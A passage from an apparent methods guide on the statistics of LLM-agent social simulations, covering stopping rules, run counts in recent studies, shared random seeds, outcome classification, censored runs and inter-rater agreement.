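What counts as one observation depends on the question, as Lin explains. Twenty runs of a model are twenty observations of how that model behaves. But if the researcher averages each model's runs to make a claim about models in general, each model counts as one observation, however many times it was run.

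### Deciding when to stop

A researcher can keep adding runs until the estimate is precise enough, instead of fixing the number beforehand. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, did this with statistical model checking, a computer science method in which software repeats a simulation until its estimates reach a chosen precision. They set the software to stop once the 95 percent confidence interval was no more than 0.1 wide.

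They applied it to Thomas Schelling's segregation model, in which agents from two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbors resemble them. In one variant, every agent followed the usual rule, and in the other, a single agent used a small Qwen model to sort its neighbors into similar and different. At each of 60 steps, they measured the share of agents content to stay where they were. Twenty runs were enough for each variant. The 20 runs took about two seconds in total without the language model and 8,917 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours, with it.

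More variable outcomes need more runs. An interval 10 points wide takes about 62 runs for a cooperation rate with a standard deviation of 20 points, and about 385 for a survival rate near 50 percent.

Measuring each variant precisely also doesn't guarantee that an experiment can tell two variants apart. Blando and colleagues found no significant difference at any step and concluded that the language model left the dynamics unchanged. But if the standard deviation were 10 points, 20 runs per variant would reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more. The agent with the language model was one of roughly 320, so its own contentment could change the overall share by only 0.3 points. The experiment rules out a large knock-on effect on the other agents, but it could not have detected a small one.

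A stopping rule based on interval width needs a minimum number of runs, because the first few may agree by luck. After three survivals in three runs, the textbook interval for a percentage has zero width, so the rule would end the experiment immediately. The exact interval avoids this because it takes 36 unanimous runs to become narrower than 10 percentage points.

Stopping as soon as the result looks good makes a false conclusion more likely. Suppose the lake survives in exactly half of all runs, and a researcher who hopes to show that it usually survives stops as soon as survivals outnumber collapses, or after nine runs at the latest. Half the time, the lake survives the first run and the researcher stops there. Otherwise, later runs can still produce a majority of survivals. The probability of ending with a majority is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 5/128 + 7/256, or about 75 percent, compared with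 50 percent if the researcher had committed to nine runs.

Stopping as soon as a result is significant also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose two models don't differ, and a researcher tests the difference after every ten runs per model, up to fifty, stopping at the first *p*-value below 0.05. Each test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one in five tests is about 14 percent. A researcher who wants to test early can keep the overall risk at 5 percent by using a stricter threshold, about 0.016 for each of the five tests.

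Interval width is a safer stopping criterion because it depends mainly on how much the runs vary and doesn't show which model is ahead. For yes-or-no outcomes, however, intervals are narrowest near 0 and 100 percent, so a chance streak of identical outcomes can still end the experiment early. The researcher should choose the target width and the minimum and maximum number of runs before seeing any results.

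### How many runs recent studies use

Repeating runs is fairly new in this field. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* cites recent reviews in which nearly all the studies reported single runs, and likens this to drawing conclusions from a single case study. Newer studies use more runs, but the number of runs still varies widely, even within one paper.

In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use seven cases to test a platform for simulating societies. In three of them, simulated households, firms or car buyers react to events over several years, and the team compares the results with official statistics. They ran each of these three cases once. The largest covers 250,000 households and 75 months, and they say that repeating runs of this size would exceed a typical research budget. On ten classic simulations, such as Schelling's, they ran each language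 model three times and the rule-based version, which served as the standard, ten times.

Other studies with few repeats include *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), in which three models talk to one another for 200 rounds, and *The Energy Society* (2026), in which agents must work to stay alive. *The Energy Society* used five seeds per setting and advises caution about small differences. Among the studies with the most repeats, *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) played each version of its two-player games 50 times when they lasted one round and 20 times when they lasted ten. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) made 30 runs per condition and counted each run as one observation.

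The last column of the table shows the gap between two configurations that a *t* test would detect 80 percent of the time with each number of runs. To allow comparison, the calculation assumes a between-run standard deviation of 20 points throughout, although the real standard deviations differ from study to study.

| Study | What one run contains | Runs per configuration | Detectable gap, in points |
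|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, economic backtests | 41 to 75 months | 1 | Spread unknown |
| Zhang and colleagues, classic simulations | 30 to 200 steps | 3 per language model | About 60 |
| *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* | 200 rounds of conversation | 3 | About 60 |
| *Redundancy Is Not Independence* | 10 rounds of discussion | 3 | About 60 |
| *The Energy Society* | A survival game | 5 | 40 |
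| Chiu and colleagues, robustness and scaling tests | A job market | 5 | 40 |
| Chiu and colleagues, default | 100 rounds of a job market | 10 | 26 |
| Huynh and colleagues | 10 rounds of payments | 10 | 26 |
| Blando and colleagues | 60 steps | 20, set by interval width | 18 |
| *When Numbers Start Talking*, repeated games | 10 rounds | 20 | 18 |
| Chiu and colleagues, comparison of prompts | A job market with 16 agents | 25 | 16 |
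| Ye and colleagues | 10 rounds of a two-player game | 30 | 15 |
| *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* | 30 days of a web forum | 30 | 15 |
| *When Numbers Start Talking*, one-shot games | 1 round | 50 | 11 |

In the labor-market study, ten runs were enough to clearly separate the top two models from Llama 4 Maverick, but not enough to rank those two against each other. Eight language models competed in the same markets. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest average share, at 15.0 ± 3.9 percent, followed by GPT-5 at 14.2 ± 5.8 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick had 3.7 percent. If the top two shares came from separate markets, detecting a true gap of 0.8 points with that much variation would take more than 1,500 runs.

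With five runs, even fairly large differences can be noise. Chiu and colleagues tested whether their prompt kept its advantage in bigger markets. Agents using it earned 2.05 times as much as agents with a standard prompt when there were 8 agents, 1.69 times with 32 and 1.22 times with 64. With 128 agents, the ratio rose to 1.75, which the team attributes to the small number of seeds. The decline from 8 agents to 64 may also be noise.

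Run counts are also easy to misreport. One paper reports 25 markets for its comparison of prompts in the main text, but 10 in an appendix table with the same averages.

### When runs are expensive

People usually object to repeating long simulations because of the cost. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens on their 60,000 attempts and acknowledge that the cost is a problem for academic groups, but they argue that acting on noise costs more in the end. Their argument doesn't help a group that has run out of money, but there are cheaper ways to get a usable answer.

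Large effects take few runs to detect. Ye and colleagues found that changing only the layout of a persona description moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, five runs per layout would almost certainly have revealed that gap. Showing that a change has no effect takes more runs. The same layout change moved another model's rate by only 1 point, and even with 30 runs per layout and the same standard deviation, the margin of error on that difference would be about 10 points either way.

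A researcher can also spend the same budget on more, smaller runs. Five runs of ten agents, with a correlation of 0.5 within each run, are worth about nine independent observations. If the correlation stays the same, ten runs of five agents use just as many agents and are worth about 17. In the fishery this would change the experiment, because five agents sharing a lake face a different problem from ten. But if Zhang and colleagues' 250,000 households don't react to one another, ten runs of 25,000 would cost about the same as the single large run and would show how much the forecast varies. It may vary very little, since averaging over so many households removes most of their individual noise, but a single run can't establish that.

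Halving the length of a run can cut its token use by more than half. When the prompt contains everything that has happened so far, the agents in a twelve-round run reread 0 + 1 + … + 11 = 66 rounds of history. In a six-round run they reread 15. Four short runs therefore involve no more rereading than one long one, although the rules and replies still use the same number of tokens per round. A few full-length runs can show when the outcome is usually settled. If nearly every lake that collapses does so by round five, six rounds will catch most of the collapses. Short runs can't test claims about slow change, such as whether conversations grow more repetitive over 200 rounds.

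Running more scenarios can be a better use of money than repeating the same ones. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) studies a bargaining game in which one side invests before the final terms are settled. Its main experiment covered 96 different scenarios, each played once under every contract and pairing of models, for 1,440 games in total. This design is more informative about contracts in general than playing a single scenario 96 times would be. A separate check repeated a few scenarios five times to see how much the results varied when nothing else changed.

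Agreement across settings can make up for having few runs in each. Chiu and colleagues tested whether revealing the winning prices makes agents bid lower, using ten versions of their market with five seeds each. Late in the game, winning bids were lower in all ten versions. If the versions were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, all ten would go the same way with a probability of 0.002. Chiu and colleagues had also expected agents to train less, but that happened in five of the ten versions, the number expected by chance.

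Some experiments will still have only one run per model, as in the Emergence World study. A single run can prove that an outcome is possible for a given configuration, such as four agents emptying the lake, but it can't establish how often that happens. If a second model's agents don't empty the lake in their only run, they may still be just as likely to do so.

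## When does giving both conditions the same seed reduce the number of runs needed?

Researchers can save runs by testing two conditions on the same simulated worlds. If one tax policy happens to be tested on a richer village than another, researchers need many runs to average out the difference. Using the same seeds for both policies gives them the same villages, so researchers can compare the results seed by seed. This saves more runs when more of the variation in results comes from things the seed controls.

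### Two tax policies, the same households

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a progressive tax leaves households more equal than a flat tax. The researcher measures inequality with the Gini coefficient of wealth, which is 0 when every household owns the same amount and 1 when one household owns everything. The seed fixes each household's starting wealth and skills and any later shocks, such as illness. The researcher runs both policies with each of four seeds.

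| Seed | Gini, flat tax | Gini, progressive tax | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.04 |

If these eight results had come from eight different seeds, the difference of 0.04 would have a standard error of about 0.09 and could easily be due to chance. But the two conditions shared seeds, which gives four paired differences. These vary much less than the results do from village to village, so their average has a standard error of 0.009.

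To see why, write *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ for the results of the two policies with the same seed. The variance of their difference is

Var(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) = Var(*Y*₁) + Var(*Y*₀) − 2Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₀).

The covariance is positive when seeds that raise one result tend to raise the other. Averaging over *n* seeds divides everything by *n*. If each policy has its own seeds, the covariance is zero and only the first two terms remain. Therefore

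Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/*n*)Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₀).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two conditions' results across seeds, rather than between agents in a run. If both conditions have the same standard deviation σ and *n* runs each, the variance of the difference between their means is 2σ²/*n* with independent seeds and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n* with paired ones. A total of *r* paired runs is then as precise as *r*/(1 − ρ) independent runs. Sharma (2025) calls this second number the effective sample size in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*

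| Correlation ρ | Independent runs that 20 paired runs are worth |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 13 |
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 200 |

If the two conditions' results under the same seed have a correlation of 0.9, each run gives as much precision as ten runs with independent seeds. At a correlation of 0.2, it gives as much as 1.25. The fishery comparison that needed 63 runs per model would need about 9 at a correlation of 0.9, but about 50 at 0.2.

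Pairing makes the comparison less precise when the correlation is negative, which happens if the seeds that raise the outcome under one policy tend to lower it under the other. For example, a stock-market boom might widen the wealth gap under a tax on wages but narrow it under a tax on capital gains that pays for transfers.

Pairing also has a small disadvantage when there are few seeds, because five differences give a less precise estimate of the spread than ten separate results do. With five seeds, the paired interval is usually narrower than the unpaired one only if ρ is above about 0.3.

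### A basic income in a simulated economy

Sharma tested paired seeds in TaxAI, a simulated economy with 100 households and a government. The households choose how much to work and save, and the government sets taxes and spending. Both use reinforcement learning, adjusting their behavior by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Sharma added a basic income, an equal payment to every household, and compared economies with and without it. The government also learns to set the size of this payment. Its goal was to raise GDP per person, reduce inequality, or both. For each goal, both versions ran with the same 22 seeds, for a total of 44 runs.

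The correlation between results with and without the basic income ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The table shows the effect of the basic income on the wealth Gini, with 95 percent intervals.

| Government's goal | Correlation ρ | Effect | Paired interval | Unpaired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.68 | −0.024 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |
| Equality | 0.91 | −0.034 | −0.049 to −0.019 | −0.081 to 0.013 |
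| Both | 0.96 | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |

The unpaired interval uses the same runs as the paired one but ignores which of them share a seed, so the estimated effect is the same. With the combined goal, the unpaired interval is 4.6 times as wide as the paired one and includes zero. Independent seeds would need about 21 times as many runs, or more than 900, to match the paired interval's width. With the GDP goal, they would need only about three times as many, and both intervals include zero.

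Sharma also measured income inequality, GDP per person and taxes as a share of GDP. Across the three goals and four measures, the paired interval excludes zero in four of twelve cases and the unpaired interval in none. The paper reports that the basic income reduced both wealth and income inequality whenever the government's goal included equality. For income inequality, its figures barely support this under the combined goal and don't support it when equality was the sole goal, where the income Gini rose by 0.002, with a paired interval of −0.021 to 0.026.

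Sharma suggests that the correlations are high because the government's learning settles into one of a few fiscal regimes, perhaps high taxes with high spending or low taxes with low spending. In this explanation, the seed determines which regime it reaches, and adding a basic income only adjusts policy within that regime. With the combined goal, the median change in GDP per person from adding the basic income was about 6 percent of the typical variation across seeds. For the wealth Gini, it was 53 percent. These figures show that the seed mattered more than the basic income, especially for GDP. They are weaker evidence for a few distinct regimes, since outcomes spread evenly over a wide range could give the same percentages.

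High correlations are less likely with language models. Sharma's agents start untrained, and the seed fixes every random draw, so it affects both what they learn and their simulated economy. A language model is already trained when the experiment starts, and its replies can vary even when the simulated world is identical.

### What language-model runs can share

Researchers can give both conditions the same endowments, shocks, seat order and scripted partners. But on commercial services, they often can't use the same random draws to select the model's words in both conditions.

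Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) used this partial form of pairing in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*. They ran 30 pairs of simulated markets, each with 15 traders, five each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The two markets in a pair had the same starting cash, holdings, investment goals and order of moves, but a news item about layoffs was worded differently in each. The models' sampling remained random. Mistral agents placed 17.5 percent of the orders in that round when the announcement gave only the facts, and 57.4 percent when it added an explanation. The shift was 39.9 points, with an interval of 32.8 to 47.5 calculated by repeatedly resampling whole pairs of markets. Even if pairing had removed 90 percent of the variance, a shift this large would have been clear without it.

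For smaller effects, the unshared noise matters more. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, analyzes a language model that does office tasks with software tools that sometimes fail. Several attempts at a task share one schedule of failures, while the model's sampling differs each time. The variance of the results then has a part that the schedule explains, σ²(world), and a remainder, σ²(model). The correlation between two attempts is

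ρ = σ²(world) / (σ²(world) + σ²(model)).

The same formula applies to two conditions if they respond to each world in the same way and vary equally. Suppose differences between simulated lakes give the cooperation rate a variance of 90 (a standard deviation of about 9.5 points). If the agents' own randomness adds a variance of 10, ρ is 0.9. If it adds 90, ρ is 0.5, and if it adds 360, ρ is 0.2. The lakes are equally well matched in all three cases, but using unmatched lakes would require ten times as many runs for the same precision in the first case and only 1.25 times as many in the last.

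Researchers who control the sampling can also use the same sampling randomness in both conditions. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give each candidate token a random bonus that is the same for both models, and each model picks the token with the highest score plus bonus. Two models that assign the same probabilities therefore pick the same token. On multiple-choice computer science questions, this reduced the samples needed to compare two sizes of Llama by 40 percent, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.4. The reduction reached 75 percent for very similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones. The method requires access to the token probabilities and a shared vocabulary, so it suits versions of one model better than models from different families. In a long game, the reduction would probably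 be smaller once the conversations diverged.

### Keeping the world's draws aligned

Even the simulated world can stop matching between two runs that start from the same seed. Many programs take all their random numbers from a single sequence. If the lake runs short of fish in only one condition, the program draws extra numbers there to divide the fish. Every later draw, such as the order of speakers, then uses a different number in each condition.

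*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) fixes this problem in disease models by giving each type of decision its own sequence of random numbers, with a set position for every agent and time step. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) instead ties each draw to a specific event, such as one agent meeting another at a given time. In the fishery, the number that determines who speaks first in round six would then be the same in both conditions, whatever happened in round five.

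Klein and colleagues tested their method on a simulated circumcision program that reduces HIV infections. Compared with reusing a seed, the method cut the number of simulations needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24 after five years. The factor fell to 2.3 after 20 years and 1.4 after 50, as the program came to affect most of the population. When language-model agents read one another's messages, runs under the two conditions may diverge much sooner.

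### Estimating the correlation in a pilot

Giving both conditions the same world takes almost no extra work, so it is usually worth doing, but planning fewer runs before knowing that it helps is risky. A pilot can run both conditions with the same ten or more seeds and measure the correlation between them for the outcome the study will report. The correlation can differ between outcomes, as it did between GDP and wealth inequality in Sharma's runs.

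Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the correlation between conditions. If the observed correlation is 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86, so sharing seeds could slightly increase the number of runs needed or cut it to about a seventh. With 30 seeds, the range narrows to 0.17 to 0.73. It is safer to plan for a value near the bottom of the range.

Sakib's design can estimate ρ from a single condition by sampling the model eight times on each of eight schedules of tool failures. If the averages for the eight schedules differ by more than the model's own randomness would produce, the excess is the part of the variance that comes from the world. This takes 64 runs, which is practical for short tasks but not for most simulated societies. The design also can't detect a negative correlation between two conditions.

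### Running every model on the same scenarios

The same idea works for more than two conditions. *ERPBench* (2026), a test of business decisions, ran models from six families on the same 100 problems, each lasting six rounds. A hard problem lowers every model's score, so comparing models within each problem (a "block" in statistics) removes much of the effect of difficulty.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how far apart two models' scores must be to differ significantly on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. For two typical models that each answer about half the questions correctly, the gap must be 11 percentage points if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points. Also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4, because most of the remaining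 noise comes from the models' sampling.

Averaging helps so much there because the number of questions is fixed. If a researcher can generate new scenarios, running a new one is at least as useful as repeating an old one. Both reduce the model's sampling noise, but only new scenarios average out differences in how well each model suits a particular scenario. Repeating a scenario helps even less when estimating a single model's average. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs of one scenario give a less precise estimate than one run each of two different scenarios.

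The analysis has to keep each scenario's results together. *ERPBench* has 100 independent observations for a claim about similar problems, not 600 model results or 3,600 rounds of decisions. A researcher who runs each scenario several times should average each model's runs within a scenario, then calculate the difference between models for that scenario. Intervals should come from the spread of these differences or from resampling whole scenarios, as Li and Bandyopadhyay did with pairs of markets. If one model's run fails for a technical reason, dropping only that run means the two models are compared on different sets of scenarios.

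*ERPBench* also put all six models into the same market for each problem. These 100 shared runs measure something different because each model's result depends on its rivals. If two models divide a fixed market, the other loses any share that one gains, so the correlation between their shares is −1.

Pairing seeds makes the estimated difference between conditions more precise, but not the estimated average for each condition. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses ten paired seeds to fix the incidents, noise and market dynamics in its simulation. It reports differences between matched runs and does not put narrow intervals on the averages.

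Sharing seeds can also change how often one model beats another. Suppose the lake survives in 60 percent of runs with model A and 50 percent with model B. With independent seeds, the lake survives only with A in 30 percent of pairs and only with B in 20 percent. If shared seeds make the lake survive with A whenever it survives with B, these figures become 10 percent and zero. The difference in survival rates is 10 points in both cases. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that this effect can change a ranking. A Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place with independent sampling, but the original ranked first alone when the models shared random draws.

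Using the same random draws in every condition doesn't always cancel out the effect of luck. Huynh and colleagues reused the same unlucky lottery draws in every condition, but the draws affected only groups that missed the target, so they often hurt Qwen's groups and never hurt Gemini's. Comparing actual payoffs game by game would have exaggerated Gemini's advantage.

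## How is the outcome of a whole run measured and sorted into types?

To compare runs of the fishery, researchers have to reduce each one to a number, a class, or both. The number might be how many rounds the fish stock lasted. Researchers can assign the class with a numerical threshold, such as "collapse" if the stock falls below 5 tons. Or a person or a model can read the transcript and choose a class from a written set of definitions, called a rubric.

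### Numbers, thresholds and readers

Measuring a run's outcome as a number preserves differences of degree, and a program can calculate the number the same way every time. Common measures are survival time, the Gini coefficient and welfare, which is the sum of all agents' payoffs. Each covers only one aspect of a run, so different measures can rank the same models differently. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of money for twelve rounds. One of them, the king, chose last and could take everything that remained. In a version where the king could also lie about the size of the pool, the pool lasted all twelve rounds in three of GPT-4o's five runs and in only one of o3's. But o3 had the longer average survival time, 8.6 rounds compared with 8.0 for GPT-4o.

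Sorting runs by a threshold produces classes that are easy to count and leave no room for interpretation. However, it discards how close each run came to the threshold, and moving the threshold can change the result.

Readers can classify things that nobody knows how to calculate, such as whether the agents agreed on a rule or just happened to take similar amounts. This makes them useful for open-ended simulations such as *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), in which each agent has more than 120 tools. But readers disagree with one another, and what agents write can be a poor guide to what they do. In Borah's study, two people judged 57 percent of the reasoning they sampled from Llama-3.3-70B's kings to be prosocial, yet the pool collapsed after two rounds in all five runs of that game. It is safer to use a program to measure whatever the log records and readers to classify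 the rest.

### When an average describes no run

If the lake lasts all twelve rounds in five runs and collapses after round two in the other five, the average survival time is seven rounds, even though no run ended near round seven.

GPT-4o's runs in the game with the lying king had two kinds of outcome, which the average and its interval don't show. Borah reports an average survival time of 8.0 rounds, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 4.8. The only five survival times that fit the reported average, standard deviation and survival rate are 12, 12, 12, 2 and 2. The interval extends from 3.2 to 12.8 rounds, even though no run could last more than twelve.

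With so few runs, a researcher can plot every one as a dot, report the share of runs in each class with an interval, and describe the runs within each class. For GPT-4o, three of the five runs lasted to the end (60 percent, with an exact interval of 15 to 95 percent), and the other two collapsed after two rounds. Across the ten fishery runs, the share that lasted to the end is 50 percent, with an interval of 19 to 81 percent. The average is still the right summary for someone who will run many such fisheries and cares only about the total catch.

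### A study of financial crises scored in two ways

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) gave each run both a class and a number. In their bank-run game, fifteen agents have deposits in a bank and decide in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank has 1.125 units of cash against total deposits of 15. The rest of its money is in assets that return 1.131 per unit if held to the end, but only 0.85 if sold early. The bank fails if it can't pay a withdrawal or if its remaining assets no longer cover what it owes. In a second game, debt rollover, eight lenders decide at different times whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. In the third, fifteen backers can each pledge one unit to a crowdfunding project that needs 14 units to launch.

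The team tested seven models under four sets of rules: a baseline and three ways for agents to commit themselves. They made five runs of each combination, 420 in all. For each run they recorded whether it succeeded and how much of the possible welfare the agents realized:

(*W* − *W*worst) / (*W*best − *W*worst).

Here *W* is the sum of all payoffs, and the other two terms are the lowest and highest totals the game allows. The score is therefore 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best.

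At baseline, the bank survived in 8 of 35 runs, or 23 percent, and average welfare was 0.215. When depositors could form a coalition and lock in their money, it survived in 26 runs, or 74 percent, and average welfare was 0.737. The survival rate and average welfare are so close because a failed bank always scores zero on welfare. It sells all its assets at 0.85, whether it fails in round two or round eleven.

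The bank becomes insolvent once depositors have withdrawn more than 8.48 units. Under the game's formulas, a bank that loses 8.4 units survives with a score of about 0.43, while one that loses 8.5 fails and scores zero. Here the game's rules create the break, so the two banks do end differently.

A threshold that a researcher adds during the analysis has no such justification. Suppose a run counts as "unequal" if its Gini coefficient is at least 0.40. If model A's five runs all score 0.39 and model B's five all score 0.41, all of B's runs but none of A's count as unequal. That difference would be statistically significant, even though the Gini coefficients differ by only 0.02. Reporting the coefficients as well as the classes would reveal this, and so would repeating the analysis with thresholds of 0.35 and 0.45.

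In the crowdfunding game, runs classed as launched can score lower on welfare than runs that never launch. Claude Sonnet 5's groups launched none of their five baseline projects and had an average welfare of 0.630. When the founder could pay backers to commit, they launched all five, but welfare fell to 0.588 because idle money earns 3 percent a round, while pledged money earns nothing until the launch. The score is about 0.64 if nobody ever pledges, and about 0.35 if everyone pledges in round one but the founder waits until round nine to launch. A researcher therefore has to decide beforehand whether launching or welfare is the main outcome.

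Fu and colleagues also tested four of the models in easier and harder financial conditions, again with five runs per combination. In the harder conditions, when the bank could pay depositors to stay, average welfare was 0.495, with a standard error of 0.286 across the four models' averages (0.979, 0, 1.000 and 0). The bank survived every run with two of the models and failed every run with the other two, so no model's average was close to 0.495. More runs of the same four models would probably reduce the standard error only slightly, because nearly all of it comes from differences between models. If the bank had a 50 percent chance of surviving each run with every model, the standard error would typically be about 0.11.

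The spread in average welfare can be narrower even when outcomes vary more between runs. With coalitions in the same harder conditions, average welfare was 0.728 ± 0.108, but three of the four models had both surviving and failing banks. Fu and colleagues show this variation by printing the number of successful runs beside each model's average. They treat rankings within a single combination as descriptive because it has only five runs.

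### Runs that are still going when the experiment ends

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had groups of ten agents fish a shared lake. The agents weren't told the formula that links their actions to their payoffs. Each agent chose how hard to fish, had to eat a fixed amount every round and starved if its balance fell below zero. Agents could also punish one another, see how well others were doing and vote on a shared rule. The team tested seven models with selfish, mixed and altruistic starting attitudes, in lakes where fish grew slowly or quickly.

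Each condition was run ten times, and every run was stopped after 50 rounds, partly to save money and partly because most populations in preliminary runs had collapsed by about that point. In the fast-growing lakes, DeepSeek-R1's groups lasted significantly longer than any other model's and often reached round 50. Groups using Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds.

If a lake is still alive when the run stops at round 50, it would have lasted longer, but the researcher can't tell how much longer. Such a run is called right-censored. Gupta and colleagues compared survival times with an analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between averages, and mention no adjustment for censored runs. DeepSeek-R1's lead probably holds anyway, since counting its surviving runs as 50 rounds makes the lead look smaller. But a limit on rounds can hide a difference between two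 conditions that both reach it. In three of Borah's games, every GPT-4o run reached the twelve-round limit, so there was no variation for the *t* test to analyze.

Suppose ten runs have a cap of 50 rounds. Six collapse, in rounds 8, 12, 15, 20, 31 and 40, and four are still going at round 50. Averaging only the six that collapsed gives a run length of 21 rounds, which is far too low because it leaves out the longest runs. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026), a paper on medical prediction, warns against discarding such cases for this reason.

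Counting each surviving lake as lasting 50 rounds gives an average of 32.6 rounds. This correctly estimates how many of the first 50 rounds a lake survives (the restricted mean survival time), but it underestimates how long lakes last in total. Such errors can be large. *Many Steps into One* (2026) measured how long software took to retire stored shortcuts that no longer helped an agent. For one group of retirement rules, adjusting for unfinished cases made the average delay seven to eight times longer.

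If runs stop at different times, for example because the money runs out, the researcher needs the Kaplan–Meier method. At each collapse, this method multiplies the estimated survival rate by the share of lakes still being observed that did not collapse. In the example, four of the ten lakes have collapsed by round 20, so the estimate is 0.6. If two of the remaining six runs stop in round 25 with their lakes intact, four are left. The collapse in round 31 then reduces the estimate to 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45, and the one in round 40 to 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.30. Counting the two stopped runs as survivors would give 0.40, and counting them as collapses would give 0.20.

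The method assumes that the stopped runs were no more likely to collapse than the others. That would be wrong if, say, long arguments between agents both used up the budget and led to overfishing.

Researchers can also study when the risk is highest. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents 20 chances to take a small reward immediately or keep waiting for a larger one. More than 80 percent of the 84,540 agents waited to the end, and the team treated them as censored, meaning that they had not given in by the time observation stopped. The team then estimated the hazard, the chance that an agent gives in at a particular step if it has not already done so. In the fishery, the same calculation would show whether the risk to lakes falls mostly in the first few rounds or continues throughout.

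Leaving out unfinished runs can also hide an effect. In the crowdfunding game, Fu and colleagues report that paying backers to commit hardly changed the average launch time, which went from round 3.4 to 3.3. But these averages exclude projects that never launched, eight at baseline and one with payments. Counting each of these as round 10, as Fu and colleagues do in another analysis, gives averages of roughly 5 and 3.5.

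### Making the classes reliable

Every run should fit exactly one class. Gupta and colleagues record a collapse when the fish stock falls to a minimum or when the first agent starves, which combines two opposite failures. Some groups of smaller models that started out altruistic fished too little and starved in a lake where fish grew quickly. Separate classes for "depleted", "starved" and "survived" would distinguish these outcomes. The scheme would also need a rule for runs in which both failures happen in the same round, and a fourth class for technical faults.

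The definitions also have to cover the last round, when agents have no reason to leave anything behind. In Borah's study, a round counts as survived if at least $12 remains in the pool afterward. When GPT-4o played a king who couldn't lie, it kept the pool near its maximum of $120 for eleven rounds, then took about $75 in the twelfth. If the other three agents took their usual $12 each, only about $9 was left. Under the written definition, that would be a collapse, but the paper counts all five runs as surviving.

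Researchers should write these rules before the main runs, because it is tempting to move a threshold after seeing the results. A pilot can expose cases that the rules don't cover. Bogdanov and colleagues developed their rubric for classifying the reasons agents gave for taking the early reward this way. Two of them independently labeled 100 explanations and settled on seven categories. A Gemini model then sorted all 14,025 explanations and could propose a new label when none of the seven applied. The model did not place 245 explanations in any category, and the team left these out of the main analysis.

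Whoever classifies a transcript should not know which model or condition produced it, since someone who expects Claude to cooperate may interpret an ambiguous run as cooperative. Researchers can remove the names and shuffle the transcripts, although a model's writing style may still reveal which model it is. If a run's type depends only on what the agents did, it can be classified from a table of actions without the conversation.

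At least two raters should label the same runs independently. For example, they might read 50 transcripts of runs in which the lake survived and decide whether the agents in each run followed an agreed rule.

| | Rater B: rule | Rater B: no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: rule | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| Rater A: no rule | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 37 | 13 | 50 |

They agree on 45 of the 50 runs, or 90 percent, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Rater A chooses "rule" 76 percent of the time and rater B 74 percent. If they chose independently at those rates, they would agree in 0.76 × 0.74 + 0.24 × 0.26 = 62 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

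κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.73.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the raters had agreed on "rule" 45 times and never on "no rule", with the same five disagreements, they would still agree 90 percent of the time, but kappa would be −0.05. Two people who almost always choose "rule" will agree that often by chance, so their labels would be no use for telling the two kinds of run apart.

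Borah reports a kappa of 0.86 between the two people who labeled reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. Bogdanov and colleagues report 0.83 between the Gemini model's labels and their own on a sample of 200. These values are high, but kappa measures only agreement. Two raters both misled by friendly language will agree on the wrong class, and two copies of one model are especially likely to make the same mistake.

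### How labeling errors distort a comparison

Even unbiased errors make models look more alike than they are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for labels with two classes. Applied to collapses, it is

reported share = (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1) × true share + (1 − *q*₀),

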